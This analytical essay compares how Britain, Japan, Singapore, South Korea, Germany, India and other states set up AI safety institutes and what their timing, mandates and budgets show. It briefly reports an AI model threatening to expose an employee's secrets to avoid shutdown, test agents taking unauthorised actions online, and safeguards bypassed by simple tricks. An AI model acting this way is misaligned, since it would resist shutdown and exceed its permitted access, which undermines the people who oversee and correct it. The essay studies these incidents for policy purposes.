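Britain opened the first AI safety institute in November 2023 to test advanced AI models. This gave other governments a foreign example to copy, which Argentina lacked when it decided how to treat gene-edited crops. Japan followed Britain after three months, Singapore after almost seven, South Korea after nearly 13 and Germany after 31. People in all four countries began using generative AI soon after its release, so none of the countries had much of an adoption lag. Their governments differed in how long they took to set up an institute, and this institutional lag makes them a useful, if very small, test of whether governments that wait longer learn more.

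### The British model

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in April 2023 with £100 million. Kore and Dhawan report in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, secured promises from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute during an international summit at Bletchley Park that November. The institute is part of the government's technology department.

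Kore and Dhawan describe four kinds of test. In automated assessments, software gives a model large sets of tasks and scores the results. In red-teaming, specialists try to make the model produce harmful output despite its safeguards. Uplift studies measure how much better people do at a dangerous task when the model helps them. In agent evaluations, testers give the model tools and a goal, then record how far it gets by itself. The institute has used such tests to study cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

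For a test before release, the company gives the institute's staff access to the model. They test it and report their findings to the company, which decides what to change and when to launch. The institute does not certify models as safe. It keeps some of its methods secret so that developers cannot prepare their models for the tests.

The institute published its first results in May 2024. It had tested five unnamed models and found that simple tricks could get past the safeguards of all five. That month it also released Inspect, free software for running similar tests.

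Britain's institute has no legal power over AI companies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) explains that ministers created it without legislation, and that it cannot make a company disclose information, change a model or delay a release. Companies can stop cooperating at any time. This weakness was evident by April 2024, when Politico reported that most of the leading developers had yet to let the institute test their models before release.

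The tests have limits too. Kore and Dhawan cite researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who warned that developers can train a model on the test questions. A small change to a product can also alter its behaviour, so results for one version may not hold for the next.

The institute has still grown quickly. It had about 30 technical researchers in mid-2024 and more than 250 staff by June 2026, according to *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association. It has £66 million a year and priority access to public computing power, and it pays more than the rest of the civil service, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026).

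### The American institute and the changes of 2025

The United States announced its institute in the same week as Britain and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency that develops measurement methods. In August 2024 the American institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It and the British institute then jointly tested some of those companies' models before release.

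At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU declared that they would cooperate on AI safety science, partly through safety institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Kenya was its only African member (*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, 2025).

A network of institutes could help latecomers by letting them reuse test methods and compare results. But the British and American institutes held most of the information about unreleased models, and companies had given it to them in confidence. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) still offered only a tentative proposal for what they should share with the other institutes.

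Both institutes then changed their purpose. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and focused it on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Kore and Dhawan report that the institute dropped bias and freedom of speech from its remit and changed "societal impacts" to "societal resilience" on its website. Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos objected to the removal of bias.

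In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made national security and American competitiveness a larger part of its work. That December the international network of AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* also reports that the United States withdrew from joint testing, and calls the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal". That seems too harsh, since other members ran a joint test of AI agents in July 2025. But followers could no longer count on getting American results through the network.

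### Japan, Singapore and South Korea

The table compares the institutes. Germany's dates are those of the government's decision and the formal start of work.

| Country | Founded | Months after Britain | Legal form | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | – | Part of a ministry | More than 250 staff, £66 million a year |
| Japan | February 2024 | 3 | Office in a public IT agency | About 30 staff in late 2025 |
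| Singapore | May 2024 | 7 | University research centre | S$50 million for the centre, from 2022 |
| South Korea | November 2024 | 13 | Part of a public research institute | Initial target of about 30 staff |
| Germany | June 2026, at work in August | 31, or 34 to the start | Virtual body drawing on two agencies | No long-term plan by October 2026 |

Japan's prime minister announced an AI safety institute in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, and it opened in February 2024. Britain had not yet published any test results, so Japan could not have learned from them. Japan was emulating Britain, although it also had its own reasons to act. It had chaired the G7 group of rich democracies in 2023 and led the group's work on a code of conduct for AI developers.

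The Japanese institute is an office of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which already worked on computer security. Several ministries help direct the institute, and its spending is hard to separate from the agency's. In September 2024 it published guides to red-teaming and to evaluating AI safety. The evaluation guide covers ten topics, including fairness and privacy, so it is broader than the British institute's current remit. Both guides are mainly for companies that want to test their own systems, whereas the British institute concentrates on testing the most advanced models itself.

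Japan has since built evaluation software. In October 2025, Japan and Germany's aerospace centre (DLR) agreed on next steps for linking that software to a German tool for checking data quality, according to DLR's *Overcoming borders for safe AI* (2025). German public researchers were working with a foreign AI safety institute before Germany had its own.

Two months later the Japanese government said it would double the institute's staff and aim for about 200, to match Britain's. Japan could look at two years of British experience when making this change, and it had not needed to delay its own institute to do so.

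Singapore named its institute on 22 May 2024, the second day of the Seoul summit. It gave the role to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which had opened in 2022 with S$50 million (about $36 million) to research privacy protection and other technologies. Also in 2022, the country's media and technology regulator released AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI systems. Singapore therefore had practice testing AI before Britain founded its institute.

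Singapore differs from the British model mainly in its attention to language. The early British and American tests were mostly in English, while people in Singapore's region use chatbots in dozens of languages. In late 2024 Singapore's regulator ran a red-teaming exercise in which people from nine Asian countries looked for biased answers in English and their own languages. Singapore and Japan then led a network exercise that tested two models' safeguards in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. The safeguards were often somewhat weaker in languages other than English.

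This is the clearest case among the four of a follower addressing a gap in the leaders' work. The state behind it waited less than seven months, and local need probably explains the work better than delay does.

South Korea announced its institute at the Seoul summit, which it co-hosted, and opened it on 27 November 2024, a week after the network's first meeting. The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large public laboratory. Twenty-four companies, universities and research bodies joined a consortium to work with it. The institute's first director said it would help Korean companies, not regulate them.

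### The institute in South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's institute differs from Britain's mainly in its legal basis. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, a month after the institute opened, and the law took effect in January 2026. It authorises the science minister to run an AI safety institute and lists its tasks, which include analysing risks, researching test methods, working on standards and cooperating with other countries. A later government could cut the institute's funding, but it would have to amend the law to remove those tasks.

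The Act also requires companies to identify and reduce the risks of any AI system that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, monitor it for accidents and report the results to the ministry. This threshold is ten times the EU's for presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, so it covered few systems at first, if any.

The institute supports this work but does not enforce the duties. If it found a dangerous fault in a system covered by the Act, it could tell the ministry, which can investigate suspected violations and order the company to correct them. Britain has no equivalent. But the penalties are light. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised companies at least a year without fines.

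South Korean legislators had debated AI bills for years and merged 19 of them into the Act. They wanted a general AI law, and the institute gained a connection to a regulator as a result of that effort, not as a response to the British institute's problems.

### Germany's first two years

Germany signed the Seoul declaration in May 2024 and then did little about it. In March 2025, *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* (Fox and Leicht, 2025) pointed out that Germany and Italy were the only signatories outside the international network. Fox and Leicht, of the German think tank KIRA Center, proposed an institute that would advise the government on AI and national security, spot new trends early and research threats. It would be a company owned by the federal government and separate from the agency that would enforce the EU's AI Act, with a budget of around €60 million a year.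 They also mentioned an open letter in which German AI researchers called for an institute.

Domestic politics explain part of Germany's delay. The governing coalition collapsed in November 2024, and a new government took office only in May 2025. But the new government did not seem to hurry either.

That July, the federal government answered questions from members of parliament in writing (Bundesregierung, 2025). The members had asked about tests in which Claude Opus 4, a model from the American company Anthropic, threatened to reveal a fictional employee's secrets to avoid being shut down. The government replied that it had no further information about those tests and that it drew on sources such as the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review that came out of the Bletchley summit. When the members asked about a central body to examine AI systems that modify themselves, the government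 referred them to a future law on market surveillance.

The German government had a reasonable argument for relying on Brussels, since the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, monitors them for unforeseen risks and reports to member states. Fox and Leicht had already countered that the AI Office has no national security mandate and that companies may be less open with a regulator than with an adviser.

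Researchers kept pressing for a German institute. Pralle and colleagues mention an October 2025 proposal for a broad institute. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* describes a detailed concept by academics at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), Oxford and two other institutions. Antonio Krüger, the head of DFKI, said in its *2026 International AI Safety Report published* that other major AI nations were a step ahead. Germany had plenty of deliberation in these two years, but mostly outside the government.

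### Claude Mythos and the decision of June 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. At first the company gave it only to selected organisations. The British institute tested it and reported that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network from beginning to end, which it did in three of ten attempts.

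Wählisch (2026) recounts in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the public debate in Germany was about whether attackers could use such a model against the country's banks and financial system. According to CERTAIN, Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in the release. Germany had to rely on what the company and the British chose to publish.

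Germany's National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided on 8 June to found an AI safety institute. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said it would follow the British model and should soon be able to test AI models such as Mythos, according to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026). The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* reported that the stated aim was to assess what advanced AI means for German cybersecurity. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) mentioned another task, reviewing laws for use in a crisis.

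Industry welcomed the decision. In a press statement the next day, Bitkom (2026) said that Germany was drawing level with Britain, the United States and France. The comparison suggests emulation, though the concern about cyberattacks was real. KI Bundesverband, the German association of AI companies, gave the same concern as its reason for wanting an institute (*Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut*, 2026).

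### A virtual institute in two agencies

The German institute, DE-AISI, is starting as a virtual body. It is not a separate legal entity and draws on two agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers security, such as hacking threats, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) covers the safety of the models. The digital ministry said in early August that this two-agency core was already working and was in contact with the French and British institutes and the AI Office. The institute formally started on 31 August in Berlin, without a ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

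This was a quick way to begin, since both agencies already had staff. But when the institute opened, the ministries had not answered questions about posts or money, according to Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026). At the end of October the government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, and said it would build the institute up step by step, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

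DE-AISI's most definite feature is its purely non-regulatory mandate. It will evaluate models and advise the government, but it will not enforce the AI Act or supervise companies. Pralle and colleagues support this mandate but point out that it fits awkwardly with the two host agencies. BNetzA has become the centre of AI Act enforcement in Germany, and BSI has enforcement powers in information security, so a company might fear that whatever it tells the institute will reach a regulator. Fifteen months before the decision, Fox and Leicht had warned against mixing the institute's role with BNetzA's.

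### How broad the institute should be

Bitkom wants the institute to study only the most advanced models and only their effects on national security and sovereignty. The risks it lists are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. Bitkom wants to exclude labour, consumer and data protection, as well as AI ethics, because other bodies handle these. According to Wählisch, DFKI researchers want a broader institute that would also look at privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in fields such as employment, healthcare and policing.

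Bitkom's members include nearly all the large global technology companies, which have an obvious interest in an institute that cannot regulate them and doesn't examine how their products treat workers or consumers. OpenAI has also lobbied for a German institute and offered its experience from other countries, according to its parliamentary lobby register entry, *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026). This could lead to vendors shaping the institute. But Fox and Leicht proposed a similarly narrow body without regulatory powers, so companies' self-interest cannot be the only reason for the design.

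The main argument for a narrow remit is that few specialists can test the most advanced models. An institute that also had to study hiring software would have fewer of them to study cyberattacks. Bitkom's assumption that other bodies have the skill to examine AI in their own fields is the weak part of its position, because data protection authorities in many EU countries already lack the staff for their existing duties.

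The government has not chosen between these views. The council's decision was mainly about cybersecurity, but the ministry has since announced a second phase with more topics and more capacity, and wants the institute to assess AI's opportunities too. Pralle and colleagues warn that this uncertainty is a problem, because a developer deciding whether to share an unreleased model will want to know whether the institute's role might later expand towards regulation. They also want the institute to be able to examine specialised systems that might fall outside the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, such as models trained on genomes that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

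### Legal form and pay

Bitkom favours a limited company wholly owned by the federal government, as do Fox and Leicht, and Pralle and colleagues call that form promising. Fox and Leicht, like Pralle and colleagues, point to SPRIND, a federal company founded to fund high-risk inventions. SPRIND's appeal is its flexibility over pay and budgets. German rules normally prevent organisations that depend on federal funding from paying staff more than comparable federal employees, which makes it hard to recruit people whom AI companies also want. A 2023 law lets SPRIND make exceptions when it has compelling reasons. SPRIND can also carry 30% of its annual federal funding into later years and move that money between approved purposes.

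A company would get these freedoms only if Parliament granted them in a new law. Bitkom wants at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year afterwards, but wants the money released only as the institute recruits top experts. That condition is sensible, because an institute with a large budget but no qualified staff could not do its work.

Participants in the German debate learned from Britain by studying how its institute recruited people, what it paid them and how it gained companies' trust. They then looked for a German legal form that would allow the same. The government has had a proposal for a federal company since at least March 2025 and has not yet accepted or rejected it.

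Public argument has often been about the institute's location instead. Saarland, Bavaria and supporters of several cities campaigned for the institute, and Saarland offered to cover its rent for a time. Berlin won the first phase because it is close to the ministries, but the site for the second phase has not been decided.

### Lessons that were public before the decision

Wählisch published his advice to Germany in September 2026, three months after the decision, but the problems he describes were already public. The table compares these problems with Germany's plans.

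| Problem abroad | Public by | Germany's plans so far |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can refuse or withdraw access to models | April 2024 | A non-regulatory mandate to encourage cooperation, with no power to demand access |
| Nobody has to act on what the institute finds | April 2026 at the latest | No procedure announced |
| A government can change the institute's purpose | February to June 2025 | No law, guaranteed budget or protected right to publish |

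Germany has responded most clearly to the first problem, by trying to make cooperation attractive. Bitkom argues that companies give the British institute access because its research is excellent and they benefit from it. If so, the institute depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines. Wählisch points out that an institute could lose its access if it criticises companies strongly. Companies can also mention government tests in their own reports without saying what the testers found.

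Latecomers may have a harder time than Britain did getting access to unreleased models. A company has limited time before a launch, and every additional government that sees a model adds to the risk of a leak. A company that already works with the British and American institutes may see little reason to add a third. Large markets such as Germany have some leverage, but by the time a smaller follower asks for access, developers might already have all the government testers they want.

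Protecting access also makes it harder to act on findings. Germany has an advantage over Britain because the AI Office can enforce EU rules against the makers of general-purpose models, and BNetzA can ask the European Commission to use those powers. A worrying result from a German institute could therefore lead to EU enforcement. But Pralle and colleagues think this prospect might deter companies from cooperating. They suggest that the institute share only general findings with BSI and BNetzA, and no confidential information about particular developers.

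That would leave German testers in much the same position as British ones. If they found a serious danger in one company's model, they could warn the company and the government but not give a regulator the evidence it would need. Wählisch wants the government to settle in advance who can demand corrective action and when the public should be told. One compromise would be to agree with companies beforehand that the institute will keep results confidential unless they reveal a danger above a stated level. South Korea's link between its institute and ministry is also worth studying, though it has hardly been in use long enough to judge.

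Germany has done the least to guard against political redirection. Wählisch recommends stable funding, open research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. Making the institute a federal company would not by itself guarantee these, because the government would own it outright, appoint its director and be able to give it instructions. A law could, for example, protect the institute's right to publish while leaving some decisions about its priorities to politicians.

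In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had given them internet access and was not actively monitoring them. Its own team discovered the problem, disclosed it and set out to change its procedures. The German government made its decision in June, before this happened, but it can still require continuous monitoring and tight limits on internet access before its own institute runs similar tests. Wählisch also wants an independent process for reviewing serious incidents.

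### Events set the dates

Countries that waited longer did not consistently learn more. Japan had no British results to study, while Singapore had two days to study them, South Korea six months and Germany two years. Yet for now Germany's institute is similar to the one Japan set up in 2024. Both lack regulatory powers and rely on existing agencies. Singapore made the most useful change to how institutes test models, and South Korea gave its institute the firmest legal basis.

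This comparison is a little unfair to Germany, whose institute had operated for only three months by December 2026. If the second phase brings competitive pay, a clear scope and a rule for handling dangerous findings, the delay will look more worthwhile. The German proposals are also more detailed than anything Japan could have written in early 2024. But much of that detail was available a year before the decision, so the later part of the delay added little.

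Each of the four governments acted when an event prompted it to. Japan acted after the Bletchley summit, and Singapore and South Korea made their announcements at the Seoul summit. A summit gives governments a reason to have something to announce, and these three had agencies or laboratories that could take on the work quickly. Germany also had suitable agencies and signed the same declaration in Seoul, but it acted only after Mythos had made the risk of cyberattacks vivid.

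Deliberation still mattered for the institute's design. When the German government wanted an institute in June 2026, it could draw on proposals that had been public for months and already included the non-regulatory mandate it chose. Without them, the government might have responded to Mythos with a hastier design or more money for BSI. But the proposals had not been implemented since March 2025, and that might not have changed without Mythos.

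Waiting also had a disadvantage that better design cannot make up for. The British institute could test Mythos because it already had trained staff, secure computers and a working relationship with Anthropic, which it had spent more than two years building. Germany knew how the British had done it but had no team of its own to test the model.

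## India, Kenya and other lower-income states: AI institutions announced and built

India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, well over a year before Germany did, but in October 2026 commentators were still urging the government to set one up. Kenya joined the international network of institutes in November 2024 without one of its own. An announcement in these countries is weak evidence that a working organisation exists, so the table lists announcements and working organisations separately.

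| Place | Announced or proposed | In place by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| India | Safety institute (January 2025), consultation on an AI law (October 2026) | 13 research projects and two policy bodies, but no consultation paper |
| Kenya | Membership of the international network (November 2024) | A part in joint tests, but no confirmed institute |
| Africa as a whole | Regional safety institute, proposed by researchers (2025) | Still a proposal |
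| Pakistan | National AI policy (July 2025) and a council to guide it | No public record of the council's members or meetings |
| Bangladesh | Second draft of an AI policy (February 2026) | A new drafting committee |
| Maldives | AI bill (April 2026) | No such bill on parliament's public list |

### India's institute and its thirteen projects

Before it acted, the Indian government consulted companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies about what the institute should do and how it should operate. It described the meeting in a written answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament.

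Ashwini Vaishnaw, the information technology minister, then announced the institute as part of the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke design, in which universities, research bodies and companies join a central hub and carry out its projects. The projects were to use Indian data and take account of the country's social and linguistic diversity.

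In May 2025 IndiaAI, the ministry division that runs the mission, invited organisations to become partners and stated that the institute "has been established". Each partner would open a "cell", and the hub would assign technical work to the cells by expertise. The mandate includes building Indian benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems), writing guidelines and training people. It does not mention testing foreign companies' models before release, the best-known part of the British institute's work.

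Spreading the institute across universities makes sense in a country that already has many AI researchers, because it saves the cost of a new laboratory and brings in people who know different languages and regions. But a developer would probably hesitate to share an unreleased model with a dozen campuses. Companies and start-ups can also become partners, so a firm that sells AI could host part of the institute that tests AI, unless IndiaAI bars the firm from testing its own products and its rivals'.

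IndiaAI had chosen eight projects in the first round by January 2025. The second round drew more than 400 proposals, and the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, announced five winners that October. Three work on detecting deepfakes, one on probing language models for security weaknesses, and one on gender bias in language models for agriculture.

A year later the total was still 13, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). IndiaAI opened the second round in December 2024, so both rounds began before Vaishnaw announced the institute. The projects are real, but they do not show that the institute has started any work of its own.

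### Money for safety

*Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*, a March 2026 report by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, gives the mission's budget. The government approved 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years, including 45.6 billion for computing power. "Safe and Trusted AI", the part that pays for the institute and the projects, gets 205 million rupees (about $2.5 million). That is 0.2% of the total and a fifth of what the mission sets aside for overheads and contingencies.

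India's safety budget averages about $500,000 a year, compared with £66 million for the British institute. Salaries are lower in India, and universities already pay many of the researchers, but this cannot make up for a more than hundredfold difference. If the whole five-year sum went to the 13 projects, each would get about $190,000, leaving nothing for the hub.

The mission has also spent more slowly than planned. According to *India AI Mission* (2026), by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, the government cut the mission's 2025–26 budget from 20 billion rupees to 8 billion during the year and set aside 10 billion for 2026–27. Those two budgets plus the small amount spent in the first year cover three of the mission's five years but total less than 18% of the approved sum. These figures are for the whole mission, so they do not show whether the safety projects had their funding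 cut.

### Why commentators still wanted an institute

On 1 October 2026, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that if India waited, other countries would define what AI safety means for the developing world. A week earlier, Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) had reported that the government had already established such an institute.

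India has a programme with the institute's name, a mandate and some funded research, but it does not seem to have an organisation with its own director, staff and laboratory. According to Business Standard, Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, told a conference in New Delhi on 7 October that the number of projects would grow once the institute was formally constituted. IndiaAI had described the institute as established 17 months before.

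The institute does not appear to have published an evaluation of any AI model. At the same conference, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". Shrivastava argued that China and the United States should not write AI safety rules without India and other countries. His case would be stronger if India had its own test results to present.

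Recent incidents also made the gap more visible. Shrivastava mentioned Anthropic's Mythos model and the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. India mostly uses models that foreign companies build, so it is exposed to faults in those models but has little say in their design. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the Indian company TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard that India needed the ability to test AI systems independently more urgently than it needed another set of principles.

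### Guidelines, committees and a summit

In April 2023, the Indian government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI (Carnegie India, 2024). In March 2024, it briefly tried to make companies seek approval for some models, then returned to a light approach. The ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025, and they rely mainly on existing laws and sectoral regulators. A Press Information Bureau summary of the guidelines lists seven principles, one of which is to prefer innovation over restraint.

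The guidelines also recommended a group of ministries to coordinate policy, an expert committee to advise it, and a safety institute, which Vaishnaw had already announced ten months earlier. The ministry created the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) on 13 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group* (2026). The government set up the expert committee within days, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). The committee's members include academics and industry associations, according to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026), a bulletin from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

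Both bodies consist largely of people who already have other jobs, so the ministry could create them with an order. An institute that tests models needs paid staff, computers and access to the models, which probably explains why it has taken longer to set up.

In February 2026 India hosted the first of the global AI summits held in the Global South. Ninety-two countries and international organisations supported the summit's declaration (Shareef, 2026, *South Asia's smallest states taught the biggest lessons in AI this year*), but its commitments are voluntary. One session discussed how developing countries could act together on safety and standards instead of remaining "rule-takers" (NeGD, *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*). The Seoul summit had helped to produce two working institutes, but India's summit did not lead to the formal constitution of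 its own institute.

### The delayed consultation paper

India's position on an AI law changed in 2026. In December 2025, the government still preferred to rely on existing laws. On 9 July 2026, S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top official, said the government would consult interested groups and begin drafting AI regulation, according to a later edition of IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. A few days earlier, The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) had quoted him as saying "the time is getting right".

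On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, with safety as its most important subject (IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026)). On 23 October he said that AI's risks now warranted a law and that the consultation would begin in the coming weeks (EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026)). The paper had not appeared by 6 December, when the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)). The same report linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption.

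The ministry's reason is a form of the late-adopter argument, since it implies that a later paper will be better informed. That could be true. If AI threatens the encryption that banks and government databases depend on, the paper should probably address it, and adding a section might reasonably take a few weeks.

The difficulty is that AI will keep changing. Suppose that a development important enough to reopen the text arrives at random about once every three months, and that each one sends the drafters back to the beginning. If they need *m* months without interruption, and developments arrive at a rate of *r* a month, then on average they will finish after

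(e^(r × m) − 1) ÷ r months.

With *r* at one-third, the results are as follows.

| Uninterrupted work needed | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.8 months |
| 6 months | 19 months |
| 18 months | about 100 years |

The last figure is an extreme case, since no ministry would start again each time. But the calculation shows that restarting is practical only for a short paper, not for a law. India's data protection bill took six years to draft and revise, and many such developments would occur while an AI law was being written if it took as long.

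Delaying a consultation paper is also less useful than delaying a statute, because the paper binds nobody and the ministry could publish it now and add questions about encryption later. Consultation is a way to collect evidence, so postponing it delays some of the learning that is supposed to justify waiting.

Much of what the paper needs to settle does not depend on the latest models. India has to decide who can inspect an AI system, who must report an accident, and who pays when a system harms someone. Other provisions, such as a list of dangerous capabilities or South Korea's threshold for computing used in training, go out of date quickly. A law could leave those to regulations that the ministry can revise, much as Argentina avoided listing gene-editing techniques in its rule.

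Indian officials have also cited AI developments as reasons both to regulate and to delay regulation. In October Shrivastava cited Mythos and the Hugging Face attack as reasons to regulate. Two months later the ministry postponed the first step towards regulation, citing advances in AI.

Indian policy papers can evidently also run late for more ordinary reasons than a new model. A separate government committee on AI and copyright finished its first working paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the second was still not ready in October 2026.

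By early December the AI paper was only four weeks late, too short a delay to count as drift. Waiting will have helped a little if the ministry uses the paper to name the developments that caused the delay and to ask questions it could not have asked in October.

### Narrow rules and broad frameworks in South Asia

India's neighbours have had similar trouble with general AI policies. Shareef, a former technology minister of the Maldives, reviewed the region's record at the end of 2026 and concluded that it had produced more declarations than institutions.

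Pakistan's cabinet approved a national AI policy in July 2025, but the policy then stalled. The government was revising the membership of the AI council meant to guide it, and the provinces had not answered requests for their views. The ministry asked for nominations in February 2026. Shareef found no public record of the council's members or meetings by the end of the year. The delay looks like drift, since nothing suggests that Pakistan used it to study other countries' councils.

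Bangladesh has at least produced draft policies. The second, published in February 2026, proposed stricter rules for riskier systems, impact assessments for high-risk ones, and remedies for people harmed by automated decisions. On 2 November the government formed a new 16-member committee to write another draft by 15 December. Successive drafts can be a sign of learning if each corrects a fault in the last, but six weeks leaves little time to examine results abroad, and a general election in February 2026 may explain the restart better than new evidence does.

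The Maldives announced an AI bill and three other digital bills in April. The bills on digital transformation and digital identity reached a parliamentary committee in July. The AI bill was not on parliament's public list in early December.

Shareef observes that narrow AI rules advanced while broad frameworks were delayed. Sri Lanka launched an AI policy framework for higher education in May. Nepal's Supreme Court endorsed a policy that lets courts use AI services but requires judges to write the judgments. India also fits this pattern, although Shareef does not make the comparison. In February 2026, The Pioneer reported, the Indian government changed its rules to require online platforms to remove deepfakes and other AI-generated content within three hours of an order from a court or a competent authority. Its general policy was still to avoid an AI law.

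A narrow rule is easier to adopt because one ministry or court can often issue it without settling how the whole government should treat AI. That body also tends to know the work the rule covers. Judges, for example, understand what can go wrong when someone else writes a judgment, and they can forbid the use of AI to write one without testing a frontier model.

The pattern rests on a handful of cases, and the rules adopted may not be enforced. Narrow rules, such as those that courts and universities write for themselves, can also leave out the people with the least influence. People who depend on welfare payments, for example, cannot write rules for the software that decides whether they qualify.

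### Kenya, Namibia and the proposal for an African institute

Kenya took part in joint tests through its membership of the international network, including the ten-language exercise that covered Kiswahili, but membership did not require having an institute. In 2025 *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* stated that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute. *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, a study by the Centre for Communication Governance at the National Law University in Delhi, includes Kenya in a mapping of "existing and upcoming" institutes, a label that also covers plans. As of December 2026, Kenya does not seem to have set up an institute with its own staff and published results.

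*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts Kenya and Singapore as the network's only members from the Global South. Kenya had no confirmed institute, whereas India, which had announced one, was not a member.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposed a single institute for the continent, along with tests in more than 25 African languages and a yearly forum at the African Union. A shared institute would suit states that cannot each employ specialists in cybersecurity, biology and machine learning. Developers might also be more willing to give one African body access to a model than to deal with dozens of governments.

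The proposed continental institute would have no power over companies or ministries in member states, so it would need national regulators to act on its findings. African governments do not seem to have agreed on a host or a budget for it. They announced a $60 billion AI fund in 2025, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard say it is for infrastructure, talent and AI companies.

Namibia based its AI institute on gaps that its own national assessment had found. This order is sensible because a government that knows what it lacks is less likely to copy a body designed for another country's needs. But a national assessment covers matters such as laws, skills and infrastructure, so the institute would still have to learn how to check whether a particular AI system treats people correctly.

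### Harm from systems already in use

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that AI safety institutes focus on the wrong systems for most of the world. The institutes concentrate on the most advanced models, but governments in the Global South already use much simpler systems to allocate benefits, flag children at risk and match people to jobs. Hardly anyone checks these systems independently.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over the past decade. Researchers had identified 234 algorithms in the public sector in Latin America alone. In sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia and the Caribbean, Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published audit of a system in use.

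The few audits that exist found serious problems. One Latin American government used a model with 280 variables to score 3.9 million children for risk. Eticas, an auditing organisation, found that the model in practice detected poverty and often scored children who were not in its training data. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but it was never released. In Buenos Aires, court-ordered examinations showed that officials had used a facial recognition system meant for catching fugitives to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list.

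AI in India has been studied more than AI in neighbouring countries, but mostly by people outside government. Three academic audits tested commercial face or speech recognition services and found that they worked much worse on Indian faces and voices. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the state of Telangana that matches people's records across databases. Amnesty could not get access to the system, so it published its method and human rights findings instead.

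Galdon Clavell and Magaard overstate some of their critique. They attribute the *International AI Safety Report*, which independent experts write, to the network. Kenya's data protection office and Brazil's ANPD have both stopped large companies from using people's data, which weakens their claim that the institutes are the only layer of scrutiny in most of the Global South. Japan's guide to evaluating AI covers fairness and privacy, so not every institute confines itself to extreme risks.

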